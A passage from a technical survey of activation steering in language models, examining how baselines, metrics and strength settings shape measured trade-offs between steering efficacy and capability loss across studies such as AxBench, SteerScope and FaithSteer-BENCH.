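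Measures of how well steering works can mislead in a similar way. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares steering against social stereotypes in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned models. The aggregate metrics masked this difference.

A bad measure can therefore make a trade-off appear where none exists, or make a real one look smaller or disappear. The AxBench task adds a loss of relevance that no method could fully avoid, a fluency threshold misses any loss that leaves the text above the threshold, and perplexity can improve even when the text is broken. Because these errors can overstate or understate the loss, a flaw in a capability measure is not by itself a reason to think that steering reduces capability less than reported.

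## How the choice of baseline changes the answer

The measured loss in capability from steering depends on the baseline. Suppose a model scores 70 on a science test by default, 67 when prompted to be cheerful, and 60 when steered to be cheerful. Steering lowers the score by 10 points relative to the default but by only 7 relative to the prompted model, because the prompt alone lowers it by 3.

### What each comparison measures

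Write K₀ for the capability of the unsteered model, Kₚ for that of the prompted model and Kₛ for that of the steered one. Then

K₀ − Kₛ = (K₀ − Kₚ) + (Kₚ − Kₛ)

The left side is the total capability loss. On the right, K₀ − Kₚ estimates the loss from the behaviour itself, and Kₚ − Kₛ is the additional loss from steering.

This split works only if the prompted and steered models show the behaviour about equally strongly. A prompt that the model ignores will seem not to reduce capability at all. The prompt can also reduce capability through faults of its own, such as clumsy wording, so K₀ − Kₚ is an upper limit on the loss that the behaviour requires. A better prompt would lower the estimated loss from the behaviour and raise the estimated loss from steering.

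Comparing against a random direction helps check whether any disturbance of the activations would do the same damage. Yang and colleagues made a random direction by shuffling the labels on their training examples before taking the difference of means. On Gemma-2-2B, steering with it lowered the relevance of replies by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 2, while real difference-of-means vectors lowered it by 0.265. So the damage seems to depend on the direction, although the random change to the activations may also have been smaller.

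### Steering and prompting on exam questions

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) compares a steered model with both an unsteered and a prompted one. It tests Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. A user describes a behaviour, such as "be funny", and the tool writes examples with and without it, finds sparse autoencoder features that distinguish them, and chooses a value for each feature.

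The team tested Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, using 14 behaviours and 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject. The models had to reason in writing before answering, so a judge model had text to rate for behaviour and coherence, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Unsteered | Prompted | Steered | Prompted and steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B: behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
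| 8B: coherence | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 8B: accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| 70B: behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| 70B: coherence | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| 70B: accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

Compared with the unsteered models, steering lowered accuracy by 17.8 percentage points on the smaller model and 12.1 on the larger. The prompted models were slightly more accurate than the unsteered ones, so the losses measured against them are larger, at 19.9 and 13.5 points. At first sight, steering seems to have caused the whole loss and the behaviours none of it.

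But the prompts hardly changed the behaviour. On the 70B model, prompting raised the behaviour score by 0.02 and steering raised it by 0.48. If a model stays serious when asked to be funny, we can't use it to measure how much capability is lost by being funny. Sprejer and colleagues infer from the prompted results that the damage comes mainly from the steering mechanism rather than the behaviours. That may well be right, but the prompted results on the larger model are almost no evidence for it.

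The last column of the table is better evidence. On the 8B model, prompting and steering together produced more of the behaviour than steering alone, with higher coherence and 6.6 points more accuracy, so the behaviour didn't require losing those 6.6 points. On the 70B model, the combination was more accurate but showed less of the behaviour, so it was a different compromise between the two.

The averages also combine very different cases. Answers to exam questions are already formal, and the unsteered models scored 4.9 out of 5 for being professional, so steering them to be more professional could add almost nothing. Steering the 8B model to be concise left its accuracy at 60.8%, but steering it to be humorous cut accuracy to 32.2%, and steering it to be "educational and accessible" cut it to 24.7%, about what guessing would give.

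Some of the lost accuracy may come from formatting. The models had to mark their final answer with a tag, and the team counted replies without the tag as wrong. The team reports that missing tags correlated strongly with incoherent text, so most of those replies were probably bad anyway. Still, reasoning correctly but omitting the tag is a different failure from no longer knowing the answer.

The biggest limitation is that the team ran Auto Steer only at its default setting. Users who install the tool would get that setting, so the result matters in practice, but a weaker setting might have kept most of the behaviour while losing much less capability. The abstract says that methods of this kind "face fundamental capability-behavior trade-offs". Testing one tool at one setting on one benchmark supports only the more careful claim in the conclusion, that more work is needed to tell whether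 the trade-offs are fundamental or specific to particular implementations.

Sprejer had tested the same tool in January 2025, in *Mind the Coherence Gap*, and got a different ordering. That test used 10 behaviours and 30 open-ended prompts, such as "Write a story about a cat". Prompting matched or beat Auto Steer on most behaviours, and steering lowered coherence by only about 0.6 points. The rating scales differed and Goodfire has since updated its software, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But the prompts probably worked so much better in the earlier test because a request for a story gives a model more room to follow an instruction to be creative than an exam question with a fixed answer format does.

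The earlier test also included a variant in which a language model picked three features from a list of ten candidates. On the 70B model, this variant beat Auto Steer on both behaviour and coherence, so Auto Steer's choice of features caused some of the damage.

Other steering vectors reduce capability far less, even when the baseline is the unsteered model. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that accuracy on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, typically changed by less than 5% across six models. One of those models scored 22.0% on MMLU before steering, below the 25% expected from guessing, so only the other five could show a loss on MMLU.

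### Prompting at the top of AxBench

In January 2025, Wu and colleagues published the ranking that made prompting the standard opponent for steering. They tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For the steering methods they tried 14 strengths, chose the best for each concept on half of the instructions, and scored it on the other half. These are the average AxBench scores, out of 2:

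| Method | What it does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Adds an instruction written by another model | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Learns edits to the activations at four layers | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B only) | Retrains all the weights | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Trains a small set of extra weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one steering direction | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | Averages and subtracts activations | 0.239 |
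| Sparse autoencoder | Turns up a labelled feature | 0.165 |

Wu and colleagues concluded that steering was "far behind" prompting and fine-tuning, but the size of the gap depends partly on whether LoReFT counts as steering. They grouped it with fine-tuning, although it edits activations and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Yang and colleagues later counted it as steering. If it is, the best steering method in Wu and colleagues' comparison came second and easily beat LoRA.

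The gap between ReFT-r1 and the prompting baseline also widened with model size, because prompting improved more. At layer 20, prompting scored 0.731 and ReFT-r1 scored 0.509 on the 2B model, compared with 1.075 and 0.630 on the 9B model. Larger models follow instructions better, so a steering method also has to improve with size to keep the gap from growing.

The ranking is now partly out of date. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled examples to label and select sparse autoencoder features, which brought the score close to LoRA's but still below prompting, according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). Two other methods scored higher than prompting. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) introduced FLAS, which moves the activations in several small learned steps and scored 1.015 on the 2B model and 1.113 on the 9B. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026)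 trained steering to imitate prompting, and its strongest version, A-PSR, scored 0.871 and 1.120 on the same models.

On the 2B model, A-PSR had a higher concept rating than the prompt (1.06 against 0.72) but a lower relevance rating (1.43 against 1.76). The AxBench score combines the two, and the gain in concept outweighed the loss in relevance, so A-PSR's higher score doesn't mean it did less damage than the prompt. On the 9B model, both the gain and the loss were smaller.

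### Different prompts, different winners

Prompts vary in quality, though papers often treat "prompting" as a single method. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of prompt with three steering methods on 72 targets involving personality, sentiment and style. One kind described the target behaviour, and the other also included three pairs of example answers. The paper scored each method by the same kind of harmonic mean as AxBench, here out of 4.

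For broad personality targets on Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were:

| Method | Score out of 4 |
|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.52 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.46 |
| Difference of means | 2.58 |
| RePS | 2.97 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.25 |

RePS, which learns from preferred replies, scores half a point higher than the plain prompt and about a quarter of a point lower than the prompt with examples. Difference of means also scores higher than the plain prompt. A paper that used only the plain prompt as its baseline would have reported that steering beats prompting here. The prompt with examples seems the fairer baseline, because the steering methods also learned from examples, many more than the three in the prompt.

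Prompting clearly beat steering when Xu and colleagues averaged scores over all targets. On Gemma-2-9B, both prompts scored about 3.1, compared with 2.56 for RePS and 1.98 for difference of means. Much of that lead came from very specific targets, such as getting the model to include the word "hooray". Prompting handled these as well as the broad ones, while difference of means fell from 2.76 on broad targets to 0.07 on the most specific. An instruction is probably a better way to get a particular word than a general push towards enthusiasm. On some broader targets, steering matched or beat both prompts, so prompting's overall lead depends on how many highly specific targets the benchmark contains.

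### Nineteen steering methods against one prompt

Yang and colleagues' October 2026 study measures efficacy and damage separately, which makes its comparison of steering with prompting easier to interpret than one based on a single AxBench score. Their test suite, SteerScope, covers 23 methods: the 19 steering methods, two kinds of prompt and two kinds of fine-tuning. Of its 15 metrics, one measures how clearly the target concept appears, eleven measure side effects, and three cover performance in other languages and dependence on training data.

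The eleven side-effect metrics are relevance, fluency, MMLU, general language understanding, mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness, two measures of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. Yang and colleagues combine them in three steps:

1. For each metric, subtract the steered model's score from the unsteered model's, reversing the sign where a lower score is better.
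2. Divide by the metric's range, so that a loss of 0.10 always means a tenth of the scale.
3. Average over the concepts, then over the eleven metrics with equal weight.

Every steering setting that beat the prompt on efficacy also had a larger average side effect than the prompt, even with methods that had outperformed prompting on AxBench. On the 9B model, A-PSR raised the concept rating by 1.30 and had an average side effect of 0.12.

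AxBench measures damage only to relevance and fluency, which account for little of that 0.12. In a separate test on 50 concepts, A-PSR lost about 0.10 on relevance and 0.05 on fluency after rescaling. For the average over all eleven to reach 0.12, the other nine must have fallen by roughly 0.13 on average. Most of A-PSR's damage on the 9B model was therefore to qualities AxBench doesn't measure, which would help explain how the method can beat the prompt on one test and not on the other.

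When Yang and colleagues tested FLAS, it did worse than prompting even on the AxBench score. On 50 concepts with the 2B model, FLAS raised the score by 0.62, while prompting raised it by 0.84. They used their own training data and had a different model write the prompts, and it isn't clear which change mattered. A method can lose its lead when someone else sets up the comparison, as happened with the fairness methods that Cruz and Hardt re-examined.

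Equal weights are a questionable choice, since few users care as much about a bias score as about whether the answer addresses their question. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues therefore drew a million random sets of weights. For each set, they checked whether any other method at any strength beat the prompt on both the concept and the weighted side effects.

| How the weights were drawn | Prompt unbeaten, 2B | Prompt unbeaten, 9B |
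|---|---|---|
| Close to equal | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Every combination equally likely | 99.83% | 99.92% |
| Most of the weight on a few metrics | 88.61% | 92.07% |

So the result doesn't depend on equal weighting. It is weaker for someone who cares about only one or two capabilities, because in about a tenth of those cases another method did better than the prompt on both counts. The check also treats the measured scores as exact and covers only the capabilities that the eleven metrics measure.

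"Unbeaten" means that the prompt is on the frontier, not that it beats every other method. The prompt has no strength setting, so it gives a single operating point. On the 2B model, it raised the concept rating by 0.96, while A-PSR raised it by 1.31. Someone who needs the concept to be as prominent as A-PSR makes it can't get that from this prompt, whatever side effects A-PSR has.

Besides the small size and shared family of the two models, there are other reasons not to generalise too far:

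- Methods that edit a single layer always used layer 20, which is about three-quarters of the way through the 2B model but only halfway through the 9B. In AxBench, ReFT-r1 scored 0.633 at layer 10 of the 2B model and 0.509 at layer 20, on different concepts. A poor choice of layer handicaps steering and leaves the prompt unaffected.
- The task was always to add a concept. When the aim was to remove toxic language, Macocco and colleagues found that steering beat prompting.

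### Splitting the loss

We can use Yang and colleagues' figures to divide a steering method's loss into the part that comes with the target and the part that steering adds. The ratings run from 0 to 2, and each figure is the average change from the unsteered model over 1,000 replies to English instructions. A large language model wrote the "written prompt" separately for each concept. The "fixed prompt" is a single sentence, with the concept filled in, that tells the model to bring in the concept "even if it is not related to the question".

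| Method | 2B: concept gained | 2B: relevance lost | 9B: concept gained | 9B: relevance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.957 | 0.111 | 1.084 | 0.038 |
| Fixed prompt | 0.765 | 0.304 | 1.453 | 0.514 |
| RePS | 0.919 | 0.479 | 1.387 | 0.663 |
| A-PSR | 1.312 | 0.484 | 1.410 | 0.198 |

On the 2B model, RePS and the written prompt add the concept about equally strongly, so the comparison is fair. By this comparison, 23% of RePS's loss of relevance comes from the target and 77% from RePS itself.

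If the fixed prompt is the baseline, the target's share becomes 0.304, or 63% of the loss, and RePS's share falls to 37%. The steered model is the same in both calculations, so someone could make RePS look better by choosing the fixed prompt over the written one, or worse by doing the opposite.

The written prompt is the better baseline. It gets more of the concept into the replies than the fixed prompt and loses less relevance, so at least 0.193 of the fixed prompt's loss comes from its wording and not from the target. In general, the best estimate of the loss a target requires comes from the known method that reaches a given efficacy with the least loss. Even that estimate may be too high, since nobody has shown that the written prompts are the best possible.

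The choice of baseline prompt hardly affects the result for fluency. Fluency fell by 0.169 with RePS, 0.014 with the written prompt and 0.019 with the fixed prompt, so steering accounts for about nine-tenths of the RePS loss with either baseline. Mentioning an unrelated concept may pull an answer off topic without necessarily making its sentences worse.

RePS's loss relative to the written prompt was proportionally similar in other languages. When Yang and colleagues gave the 2B model instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the loss of relevance grew to 0.820 with RePS and 0.197 with the written prompt. The difference between them made up 76% of RePS's loss, almost the same share as in English, although the total loss was much larger.

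On the 9B model, the most informative baseline is another steering method, A-PSR. The written prompt is no longer a fair match because RePS adds the concept considerably more strongly. The fixed prompt is close to RePS on the concept, and using it as the baseline would attribute 78% of RePS's relevance loss to the target. But A-PSR adds slightly more of the concept than RePS and loses only 0.198 of relevance. The target therefore requires a loss of at most 0.198, so at least 70% of RePS's loss was avoidable.

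The choice of prompt can also determine which approach looks better in the 9B results. Compared with the fixed prompt, A-PSR produces nearly the same amount of the concept with less than half the loss of relevance, though its text is a little less fluent. Compared with the written prompt, it produces more of the concept but loses more quality, so neither is clearly better.

Some of the relevance loss that this split attributes to steering may come from the training examples. Yang and colleagues generated them by telling a language model to work the concept into its replies even if the result was "not fully coherent". A method that learns from such replies may learn to drift off topic as well. LoRA, which trains extra weights on the same kind of replies and adds no steering vector, gained 1.078 on the concept on the 2B model but lost 0.304 in relevance, 0.193 more than the written prompt lost.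 Learning from these examples can therefore reduce relevance even without steering. Training RePS on better examples would show how much of its loss comes from the examples.

### When weak steering improves other scores

Steering can also produce a net gain in capability, as some of Yang and colleagues' weak interventions did. To test whether any small disturbance would raise scores, the team reversed the steering directions and reran MMLU on the 2B model. Some of the gains disappeared, and others turned into losses.

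Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the concepts are entangled with the ability the test measures. If small disturbances helped in general, steering in the opposite direction should have helped too. A reversal that turns the gain into a loss is stronger evidence than one that only removes it, because a gain due to chance would usually disappear as well. The team ran this check on only one benchmark and one model, so it can't show how common such gains are.

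The MMLU scores are also averages over 500 concepts, most of which have nothing to do with exam questions. Either a few concepts helped a lot, or many of the steering vectors share a component that helps the model choose the right answer. For example, they might all weaken a bias towards one answer letter. Yang and colleagues didn't test this, but steering with the average of all the vectors would be a simple way to check.

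These gains affect how we should read a drop in capability measured from the unsteered model. If weak steering adds more of the concept and also raises the MMLU score, it beats the unsteered model on both measures, so the unsteered model isn't on the frontier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 55 without steering, 56 with weak steering and 51 with strong steering. Strong steering lowers the score by 4 points from the usual baseline, but by 5 from the best setting available.

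## What reporting the whole frontier shows

Papers often report each steering method at a single strength, and the winner can change at another one. In this invented example, the unsteered model scores 70 on a capability test:

| Strength | P: efficacy | P: accuracy | Q: efficacy | Q: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 | 69 | 20 | 68 |
| Medium | 45 | 66 | 40 | 65 |
| High | 60 | 56 | 60 | 63 |

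At low and medium strength, P dominates Q. At high strength, both reach an efficacy of 60, but Q is 7 points more accurate, so Q dominates P. Two papers that tested at different strengths could therefore recommend different methods, even if both measured correctly.

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, the ranking of two methods similarly depends on the minimum text quality required. PCA, one of the paper's baselines, builds the steering vector from the directions in which the target's activations vary most. With a minimum quality of 50 out of 100, PCA strengthened personality traits by 28% and Linear-AcT by 26%. With a minimum of 85, PCA strengthened them by 20% and Linear-AcT by 24%.

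*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends plotting a curve for each method, partly to avoid the objection that the researchers picked a flattering operating point. But curves can cross, so readers still need a way to compare them.

### Three ways to compare curves

One way to compare P and Q is to fix the capability loss and compare their efficacy. If a user can accept a loss of 2 points, P reaches an efficacy of 30 and Q reaches 20. If the user can accept 7 points, P reaches 45 and Q reaches 60.

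*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) uses a version of this rule for sparse autoencoder features. For each of 40 features, it takes the highest strength that keeps incoherence at or below 10%. The highest allowed strength isn't always the most effective, since many of the behaviours Bas and Novak tested peaked early and then faded as strength increased. Choosing the allowed strength with the largest effect is safer.

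Comparing methods under the same limit on capability loss can change a conclusion. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) compares activation steering with its own method, FPCG. Activation steering produced many more outputs that were incoherent or broke the required format. When the comparison included only steering strengths that degraded fewer than 10% of outputs, the two methods steered about equally well.

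Another way is to fix efficacy and compare capability, which suits a user who knows how much of the behaviour they need. If efficacy must be at least 40, P has an accuracy of 66 and Q has 65. If it must be at least 60, P has 56 and Q has 63. Some methods may never reach the required efficacy, and a fair report counts those as failures instead of leaving them out.

The third way is to measure the area that each curve dominates. At every level of efficacy, take the best accuracy that the method can offer with at least that much efficacy, and add up how far it lies above some floor. With a floor of 50, the areas are:

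P: 30 × 19 + 15 × 16 + 15 × 6 = 900

Q: 20 × 18 + 20 × 15 + 20 × 13 = 920

Q wins narrowly. With a floor of 60, P's strong setting no longer counts, and P wins by 360 to 320. The area is useful for summarising many curves, but researchers should choose the floor before seeing the results. They should also test each method at the same number of strengths, because extra points can only add to the area.

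All three comparisons also depend on whether researchers choose one strength for all targets or a separate one for each. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, PCA's average curve for emotions lies well below CAA's. But PCA scores higher than CAA (249% versus 236% at a minimum quality of 85) when each emotion gets its own strength. PCA's best strength varies more between emotions, so no single strength works well for all of them.

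### Steering within a loss budget

Raj applied the fixed-loss comparison to CAA with unusual care about how to choose the settings. The study covered four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. It tried to raise and to lower seven behaviours, among them sycophancy, refusal, hallucination and corrigibility. The procedure had four steps:

1. Build a steering vector for each behaviour at every layer, and rescale the vectors so that all seven have the same length within a layer.
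2. Choose the layer by its effect on behaviour alone. After a rough scan of all layers, try nine neighbouring ones at strengths from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5. Take the layer where the best upward and downward effects add up to the most.
3. Choose the strength at that layer. Measure accuracy on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (predicting how everyday situations continue), and discard any strength that might lose more than a set budget. Keep the most effective of the rest.
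4. Freeze the setting and test it on new questions, without choosing again if it fails.

The behaviour score is

B(α) = average of p⁺ / (p⁺ + p⁻)

where p⁺ is the model's probability for the answer that shows the behaviour and p⁻ its probability for the opposite answer. The gain G(α) is B(α) − B(0) when the aim is to raise the behaviour, and B(0) − B(α) when the aim is to lower it.

For capability, Raj computed the change in accuracy on each test and a 95% lower confidence bound, L, by resampling the questions 10,000 times. The strictest of the three bounds decides:

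C(α) = min(L for MMLU, L for ARC-Challenge, L for HellaSwag)

α* = the strength with the largest G(α) among those where C(α) ≥ −ε

The budget ε was 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. A strength of 0 was always allowed, so the procedure could end with no steering. A setting passed the final test if the lower bound on its gain was above zero and all three capability bounds were still within the budget.

Four models, seven behaviours and two directions give 56 combinations for each budget:

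| Budget | Combinations with any steering | Survived the final test | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

The behavioural effects were almost unchanged on held-out data. Across the 109 distinct settings, the average gain was 0.125 on the data used for selection and 0.124 on held-out data, with a rank correlation of 0.945. Most of the failures under the strictest budget were failures to preserve capability. Of the 24 settings under that budget, 23 still changed the behaviour, but only 9 kept all three capability bounds within the budget.

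These results may understate what CAA can do. Raj chose each layer without looking at capability, and another layer might have given nearly the same effect with less damage. The tested strengths were also far apart. Under the 1-point budget, 32 combinations ended with no steering, and some might have stayed within it at a strength of 0.25, which Raj didn't test.

### Why a one-point budget is hard to pass

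Raj acknowledges that the low survival rate at 1 point may partly reflect the cautious confidence bounds. We can estimate how much.

Suppose an edit changes whether the model is right on 5% of questions, fixing as many answers as it breaks, so that the true loss is zero. A limited sample of questions will rarely show exactly zero. If a share c of answers changes and the test has n questions, the standard error of the measured change in accuracy is

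√(c/n) = √(0.05/1,500) ≈ 0.0058

or about 0.58 percentage points. The lower end of a two-sided 95% interval lies 1.96 standard errors below the measured change, which is 1.13 points. To pass a 1-point budget, this harmless edit therefore has to show an improvement of at least 0.13 points.

| Budget | Measured change needed to pass | Harmless edit fails one test | Harmless edit fails at least one of three |
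|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | Gain of 0.13 or more | 59% | 93% |
| 3 points | Loss of 1.87 or less | Under 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 5 points | Loss of 3.87 or less | Almost never | Almost never |

With a one-sided bound, the edit would fail a single 1-point test 46% of the time, so its chance of passing is about even with either bound. It must pass all three tests, which is much less likely. A strict budget can therefore make sampling noise look like a loss of capability.

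How often a harmless edit fails a 1-point test depends on how many answers it changes. If it changes 1% of them, it fails a single test about 3% of the time. If it changes about 2%, it would survive all three final capability tests roughly 38% of the time, close to the 37.5% that Raj found. So we can't tell from the survival rate at 1 point whether the real edits were harmless.

The 3-point budget is more informative. Eleven of the 55 settings failed the capability part of the final test. Noise alone could cause that many failures only if harmless edits changed more than a tenth of all answers, so some of these losses are probably real. The procedure also favours strong settings that only just fit the budget, and those can easily exceed it on new questions.

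A harmless edit that changes 5% of answers needs about 6,500 questions to pass a single 1-point test 95% of the time. The two ARC-Challenge sets in the study together have only 2,590. With fewer questions, reporting the measured change and its interval is better than relying on whether a setting passed.

### Losses outside the protected tests

A budget protects performance only on the tests that researchers include in it. Raj tried the settings chosen under the 3-point budget on GSM8K, which was not used in the selection, and accuracy fell by 10.24 points on average.

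That average is very uncertain because the test used only 64 questions. One question is worth 1.6 points, and if a fifth of the answers change, the standard error is about 5.6 points. Only 14 of the 56 conditions showed a clear fall, while the intervals for the other 42 included zero. Steering may still have been harmful in those 42, since the test could easily have missed a loss of several points. Averaging over conditions reduces the uncertainty less than it seems to, because all of them used the same 64 questions.

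Still, larger edits tended to reduce accuracy more in all four models, which would be odd if the losses were only noise. The contrast with the protected tests may arise because GSM8K requires the model to write out several steps, and the edit acts on each new token. An error in an early step can make the later steps wrong.

The steered models also became worse at predicting existing Wikipedia text, with perplexity up by 6.63% on average.

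The efficacy side of the frontier was also narrower than it looked. Raj asked the models 24 open-ended questions for each of three behaviours, and another model scored the replies from 0 to 4:

| Behaviour | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Sycophancy moved in both directions as intended. Refusal went down but not up, and hallucination only went up. The table excludes 12 of the 288 sets of three replies, which Raj dropped because at least one reply in each was still running after 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from steered versions of Llama 3.1. Dropping them keeps the comparison paired but removes an obvious kind of damage from the scores.

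### Controls matched for disruption

Even a clear gain in the target behaviour may not come from the concept the vector is supposed to represent, because any large enough disturbance might change the answers. Researchers often check this with random vectors of the same length, but two vectors of equal length can disrupt a model's output by very different amounts.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, match the disruption instead. They measure it with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart:

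κ = average KL(unsteered probabilities ‖ steered probabilities)

The average is over prompts unrelated to the target behaviour. For a small edit of strength s along a vector v of length 1,

κ ≈ ½ s² vᵀFv

where F is a matrix that describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to a push in each direction. Equal length fixes s but not vᵀFv. Luo and colleagues therefore adjusted the strength of every vector, real or random, until κ was between 0.09 and 0.11, without looking at the behaviour. This resembles comparing methods at a fixed capability loss, although the same κ could come from harmless rewording or from wrong facts, so it can't replace a capability test.

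The main test used a vector against sycophancy on Qwen3-14B. The vector raised the behaviour score by 4.23, while 320 matched random directions raised it by 1.12 on average, or 26.5% as much, and none raised it as much as the real vector did. A random direction is as likely to occur as its opposite, so effects that reverse with the direction should average out to zero. The average of 1.12 suggests that disturbing this model tends to make it less sycophantic, whatever the direction.

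The reversed vector lowered the score by 3.90, almost as much as the original raised it. If disturbance simply added 1.12 to every score, the reversed vector would have lowered it by about 2, so the 1.12 doesn't mean that a quarter of the real vector's effect was generic.

Luo and colleagues also tried a stricter control. They rebuilt the vector from the same pairs of examples after randomly swapping which member of each pair counted as showing the behaviour. Four of the 320 rebuilt vectors had a larger effect than the original, so the original failed their preset test. But all four pointed in nearly the same direction as the original, with cosine similarities above 0.8 (1 means the same direction). A quarter of all the rebuilt vectors had similarities above 0.5. The swapping had left much of the original direction in place, so the failure is weak evidence that the original vector was unspecific.

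Raj ran disruption-matched controls at all 109 settings. CAA's average gain was 0.124, while the random directions averaged between 0.000 and 0.014, depending on the model. Those averages combine settings meant to raise a behaviour with settings meant to lower it, so the effect of a disturbance that always shifts answers the same way would mostly cancel out. Reporting the raising and lowering settings separately would show whether that happened.

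The efficacy score may measure the wrong thing. Luo and colleagues presented 64 facts twice, once with a user who was wrong and once with a user who was right. They tested two models with two scoring methods each. In all four cases, steering improved the score when the user was wrong, which is the result a sycophancy test would normally report. In three of the four, it also lowered the score when the user was right. In those cases the model had probably become more inclined to disagree, which would look like reduced sycophancy on a frontier based only on mistaken users.

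### One calibrated setting

There is also a case for testing only one setting. Someone who deploys a steered model has to choose a strength in advance and can't adjust it for every unusual prompt. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, test steering this way. They choose one strength for each method and model on separate calibration data, then check whether it passes three gates:

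- Control: the target answer is likely enough, and steering has raised its probability by at least 0.15, without too much variation between questions.
- Capability: average accuracy on four unrelated tests falls by no more than 2 points.
- Robustness: the probability of the target answer stays at 80% or more of its normal value even under the worst of several changes to the prompt.

A frontier measured only on ordinary prompts doesn't show how steering performs when the prompt changes. With CAA on Llama 2 7B Chat, the probability of the target answer on hallucination questions was 0.78. It fell to 0.67 when the prompt gave the model an official role, and to 0.72 when the answer options had numbers instead of letters.

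But the rule for choosing the strength is

α* = the strength with the highest control score on the calibration data

with no term for capability. (An appendix describes the search as balancing strength against coherence, but coherence doesn't appear in the formula.) The benchmark picks the setting for control alone, then fails it if capability has dropped by more than 2 points. On three of the four models with published settings, the chosen strength was 1 for CAA and 20 for the other methods. Those numbers aren't directly comparable, since the vectors may differ in length.

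On Gemma-7B, for instance, CAA raised the refusal score from 0.42 to 0.58 and passed the capability gate, while ITI raised it to 0.64 and failed. A weaker ITI setting might have reached 0.58 and passed too, but the benchmark measures capability only at the chosen strength. The comparison is clearer on Llama 2 7B Chat, where both methods raised the refusal score from 0.65 to 0.77. Capability fell 11 points with ITI and rose 1.5 with CAA, so CAA was better at that level of control.

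The robustness gate has a different problem, which is that a method can pass because its original score was low. The gate's hardest test encodes the question in Base64, which turns ordinary text into a string of letters and digits. Under Base64, CAA's refusal scores on the four models were between 0.48 and 0.51, about what guessing between two options would give. The models may have been unable to read the questions. Only CAA on Gemma-7B passed the gate, although its Base64 score was no better than the others. Its original score was only 0.58, so it kept 83% of that score when it fell to 0.48. On Llama 2 7B Chat, CAA fell from 0.77 to 0.51 and failed.

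Ding and colleagues acknowledge that a single point doesn't capture the full frontier. Researchers could easily combine the two approaches by first tracing the curve, as Yang and colleagues do for each method with adjustable strength. They could then freeze one or two points that meet a stated capability limit and test those on unusual prompts.

### What a frontier report should contain

- Efficacy and capability at every strength tested, including zero, with equally many strengths for each method.
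- The size of each edit relative to the model's normal activations.
- Efficacy at two or more capability limits, fixed before the researchers see the results.
- A clear separation between the data used to choose settings and the data used to test them.
- The number of questions, the confidence interval, and how many answers went from right to wrong and from wrong to right.
- At least one capability test that played no part in choosing the settings, and some free text.
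- Every target for which no setting met the limit, and every reply that broke down or never ended.
- Control directions matched for disruption, with results for raising and lowering the behaviour shown separately.
- The distribution of answer labels before and after steering, as *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) recommends, because an edit that merely favours one label can look like better reasoning.

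## Changing the direction of the edit

Wolf and colleagues' theorem predicts a loss of capability because it assumes that steering randomly disturbs the answers to unrelated questions. Several methods are designed to keep those answers unchanged. They use information about how the model handles ordinary tasks to adjust what they add to the activations, so that it interferes with those tasks as little as possible.

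### An edit that vanishes on ordinary prompts

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, wanted models to refuse harmful requests more often. The usual approach adds the same refusal vector r on every prompt, which also makes the model refuse harmless requests and do worse on ordinary tasks. Sheng and colleagues instead made the edit depend on the activations h themselves:

h′ = h + αDh

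D is a matrix. For harmful prompts, Dh should be close to r, and for ordinary prompts it should be close to zero.

The second condition comes first. Put the activations from a sample of ordinary prompts into the columns of a matrix B, and let P be the projection that removes every direction those activations use, so that PB = 0. The directions that survive form the null space. If D = WP, then

DB = WPB = 0

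whatever W is. Sheng and colleagues are then free to choose W by regression, so that WPh comes as close as possible to r on harmful prompts.

Suppose activations had only two entries and the ordinary prompts in the sample used only the first. P then sets the first entry to zero. If a typical harmful prompt has activations (3, 2), P turns them into (0, 2), which W has to map to r. An ordinary prompt at (5, 0) becomes (0, 0) and gets no steering. But an unusual harmless prompt at (5, 0.5) gets a quarter of r, because no ordinary prompt in the sample used the second entry.

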